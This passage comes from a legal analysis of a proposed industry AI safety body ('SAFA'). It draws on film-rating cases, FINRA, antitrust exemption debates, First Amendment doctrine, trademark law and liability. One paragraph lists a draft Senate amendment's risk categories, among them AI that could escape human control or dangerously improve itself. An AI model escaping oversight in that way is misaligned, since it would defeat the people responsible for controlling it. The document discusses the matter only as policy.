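In *Miramax v. MPAA* (1990), Miramax asked a New York state court to overturn CARA's X rating of Pedro Almodóvar's *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!* as arbitrary, so the case was not really about antitrust. Justice Charles Ramos left the rating in place because Miramax had not shown that CARA treated the film differently from others. But he sharply criticised the rating system, which he thought relied on what parents would find offensive and paid too little attention to expert evidence about harm to children. About two months later, the studios' association replaced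 X with NC-17.

The distributor of *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer* alleged that CARA had given the film an X because the company did not belong to the Motion Picture Association of America. In 1995 a federal appeals court let the distributor pursue a claim that the association had broken its contractual duty to act in good faith. A developer that paid SAFA for a review could make a similar claim if SAFA rejected its model but had approved an equally dangerous one from one of SAFA's founders.

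Courts have mostly declined to replace CARA's judgement with their own. They might be even more reluctant to overrule specialists on whether a model can help make a weapon. But a judge who couldn't assess SAFA's technical reasoning could still check who had voted, whether the founders got the same tests as other companies, and whether SAFA had followed its own rules.

### The dispute over an AI exemption

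SAFA would have less legal protection than FINRA. Thomas points out that FINRA can coordinate standards among rival firms without antitrust liability because Congress wrote its structure into law. A private agreement between three AI companies has no such protection, even if the companies copy FINRA's committees and rules.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for antitrust permission so that rival developers could coordinate a slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion, said at Georgetown University that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging"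 (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already drafted a narrow exemption, which they submitted as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July. The amendment covers the risk that AI could, among other things, help create weapons, disrupt critical infrastructure, escape human control or dangerously improve itself. Its text appears in the same issue of the Congressional Record as *Senate Resolution 801* (2026).

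Under the amendment, companies could share information or assistance about these risks without telling the government first. They would have to notify the attorney general in writing before coordinating a delay or limit on a model's release, training or use. The notice would have to describe the risk and the proposed restriction, but the companies would not need the attorney general's approval.

A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security purposes. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. The exemption for information-sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. The draft does not apply the same exclusions to coordinated delays, presumably because an agreement to withhold a product is hard to distinguish from some of the excluded conduct.

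The draft would therefore let several developers agree to delay their own models, but it is less clear that they could make an outsider wait. It covers exchanging information and assistance to coordinate a delay, and a court might not read that as permission to cut off a competitor's access to cloud computing. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. The exemption appears not to have become law by early December.

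Many antitrust experts doubt that an antitrust exemption is necessary. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the anonymous contributors opposed one but wanted guidance from the agencies. Some suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One contributor warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the 1978 engineers' case, objected to letting officials trade competition against safety at all.

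Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law allows more coordination than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, if a standards body notifies the government of its work, a 2004 law limits most of its potential damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. That would help SAFA more than its members, because the law does not give the same protection to companies that help set the standards.

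A business review letter would reassure the companies somewhat, but it would not stop a rejected developer or a state from suing. It could also become less reassuring after a change of administration. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the FTC as now as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, after a Supreme Court ruling that weakened the commission's independence. Asking both agencies would therefore be less useful than it used to be.

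American approval would not make the body legal in Europe, where its founders also sell their models. Europe's top antitrust official thinks competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At the same time, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

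### Which kinds of cooperation carry the most risk

Hovenkamp thinks a bare agreement to restrain AI innovation is unlikely to work. Profit-maximising companies would choose the pace that suited them, which would probably be much slower than the best one for the public. He cites a 1969 case in which the government accused carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. An agreement to slow development can therefore make a product more dangerous, and a court would need some way to tell such agreements from those that make a product safer. Hovenkamp accepts that a serious enough threat might change the courts' attitude.

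He is more favourable to members of a properly run standards body agreeing not to deploy products it has found unsafe. The body applies a standard to each product, with evidence that outsiders can challenge, while a general slowdown restricts every product, including safe ones.

| Activity | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing shared tests that anyone can use | Low | Helps customers compare models |
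| Certifying auditors by published criteria | Low | Rivals can hire the same auditors |
| Sharing details of a vulnerability | Low to moderate | Companies might also exchange commercial plans |
| Each company deciding alone what to do with a test result | Low | No agreement on the decision |
| Members promising not to release a model that fails an objective test | Moderate to high | An agreement to withhold products, with a safety reason |
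| Cloud companies jointly refusing an outsider's model | High | Could exclude a competitor |
| Rivals agreeing to slow all development | Highest | Less innovation, whether or not a product is dangerous |

These rankings are rough, and how a body carries out an activity matters as much as which activity it is. For example, shared tests become riskier if the founders design them so that open-weight models fail. Ball recommends that developers exchange safety information through a government or private intermediary, because sharing it directly could break antitrust law. SAFA could be that intermediary if it did not pass release dates, prices or customer details to its members.

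The legally safest version of SAFA would publish test results and let each developer and cloud company decide what to do. Game ratings work roughly this way, and they can be effective when a few distributors, such as the console makers, independently make the same decision. But a developer who expects a rival to release anyway has a reason to release too, and SAFA could not arrange for both to wait without making an agreement.

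### The family viewing hour and official pressure

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private company can normally refuse to publish or carry anything it chooses. But if officials coerce the company into refusing, a court may treat the refusal as government censorship.

American broadcasters faced this problem in the 1970s, when Congress was pressing the FCC to act on sex and violence on television. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, met the heads of the three networks and urged them to keep the early evening suitable for families. The networks agreed, and the National Association of Broadcasters added the rule to its code. From September 1975, programmes unsuitable for a general family audience were not supposed to air before nine o'clock. CBS moved its popular comedy *All in the Family* later in the evening.

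Writers, directors, actors and producers sued, and in *Writers Guild v. FCC* (1976), Judge Warren Ferguson found that Wiley had threatened the industry with government action and that the networks had given in. He held that the FCC had violated the First Amendment and that the networks and their association shared responsibility. A network could still schedule family programmes at eight if it made the decision itself.

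An appeals court vacated the judgment in 1979 because it thought the FCC should have considered the dispute first. The FCC later concluded that its chairman had not coerced anyone. The 1976 decision is therefore not binding, but the Supreme Court has since applied a similar principle. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it unanimously allowed a lawsuit to proceed against a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop a gun-rights group. The Court explained that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it to suppress speech.

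The White House pushed SAFA's founders to agree on standards about three months after the export controls on Anthropic. In July it was also reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A developer could reasonably think that refusing to cooperate would have consequences.

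That probably isn't enough to make every SAFA rule government action, because a request to write common tests leaves the companies to decide what the tests contain. A court would be much more likely to find coercion if an official told SAFA to reject a particular model and hinted at export controls if it didn't. The White House can reduce this risk by putting its requests in writing and keeping its officials out of individual decisions.

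Official encouragement does not give the companies antitrust protection either. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court replied that only Congress could grant immunity. Government involvement in SAFA could therefore be enough to support a free-speech claim but too little to give its members an antitrust defence.

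### Laws that enforce private ratings

Legislators have sometimes tried to enforce private ratings by law. In 1970 federal courts blocked a Pennsylvania law on film previews and an ordinance in Kenosha, Wisconsin, on admitting minors, both based on the film association's ratings. In 2006 another court blocked a Minnesota law that would have fined children under seventeen for buying or renting games rated M or Adults Only. These laws restricted speech using a private body's criteria, which did not have to satisfy the Constitution and which the body could change without asking the legislature.

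A law requiring SAFA's approval for every frontier model would raise a related problem even if the Constitution did not protect models as speech, because a legislature may not hand government power to a private body without adequate supervision. Thomas would therefore give a federal agency the final say over an AI body's rules and punishments. This limit has constrained even FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business.

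### Whether releasing a model is speech

American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court ruled in 2001 that a website could not post a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because the law targeted what the program did.

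This reasoning is hard to apply to model weights. Researchers publish them to share their work, which resembles speech, but nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument, and people who download them usually want to run the model. A rule based on whether a model can carry out a cyberattack would probably have a good chance in court because it targets a function, while a rule against models that express certain political opinions would have very little chance.

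Whether a model's output is protected speech is a separate question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to continue against the chatbot company Character.AI, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other courts may disagree, and users also have an interest in receiving information.

If releasing a model counts as speech, a compulsory government review before release will need strong safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the film was not protected speech. Courts might not require all of this for a cyberattack test. But a law making the second stage of Hassabis's plan compulsory would be legally safer if it kept the 30-day limit, listed the dangerous abilities precisely, and gave developers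 a fast appeal to a judge.

### Trademarks, contracts and lawsuits over ratings

A private body that cannot ban anything can still fine or expel members under their contracts, and it can use trademark law to stop others from using its label. The film association registered its other ratings as marks but left the X unprotected so that producers could apply it to their own films. Pornographers did so, and some advertised "XXX". By 1990, audiences could learn little from an X about what CARA thought of a film. The association registered NC-17 so that only CARA could give it.

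The association still protects its ratings. In October 2025, Meta announced that Instagram accounts for teenagers would follow standards based on PG-13. The association sent a letter demanding that Meta stop making the comparison, which it called false and misleading. Meta replied that it had never claimed to have the association's certification. The two reportedly settled in 2026, with Meta agreeing to use the term much less and add a disclaimer. Meta could still filter Instagram however it wanted, because a trademark protects the name of a rating, not the idea behind it.

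SAFA could likewise register a certification mark and sue a developer that falsely claimed its approval. Under American law, the owner of such a mark may not sell the kind of product it certifies, so SAFA would have to own the mark independently of its founders. The owner also may not discriminate against a product that meets its published standard. If an open-weight model passed, SAFA would have to certify it or risk losing the mark.

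People who say that a rating body's ratings caused harm can also sue it. In *Forsyth v. MPAA* (2016), a father argued that films with smoking should carry an R rating because they led children to smoke. A federal judge in California dismissed the case. He found that the First Amendment protected the ratings as opinions about what parents would think suitable, and that a PG-13 rating was not a promise that a film contained no tobacco.

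A statement that a model has passed a safety test is more like a factual claim. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal. In 2014 the privacy certifier TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped promised yearly checks in more than 1,000 cases. SAFA could face similar charges if it said it retested models every six months but did not.

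The shoe buyer could argue that she had relied on the seal. Someone hurt in an AI-assisted attack might never have heard of SAFA, and would probably need a different legal theory to recover damages from it. SAFA could reduce its liability risk by stating exactly what it tested and how uncertain the results were. But if it disclaimed all responsibility, insurers and cloud companies would have less reason to trust its approval.
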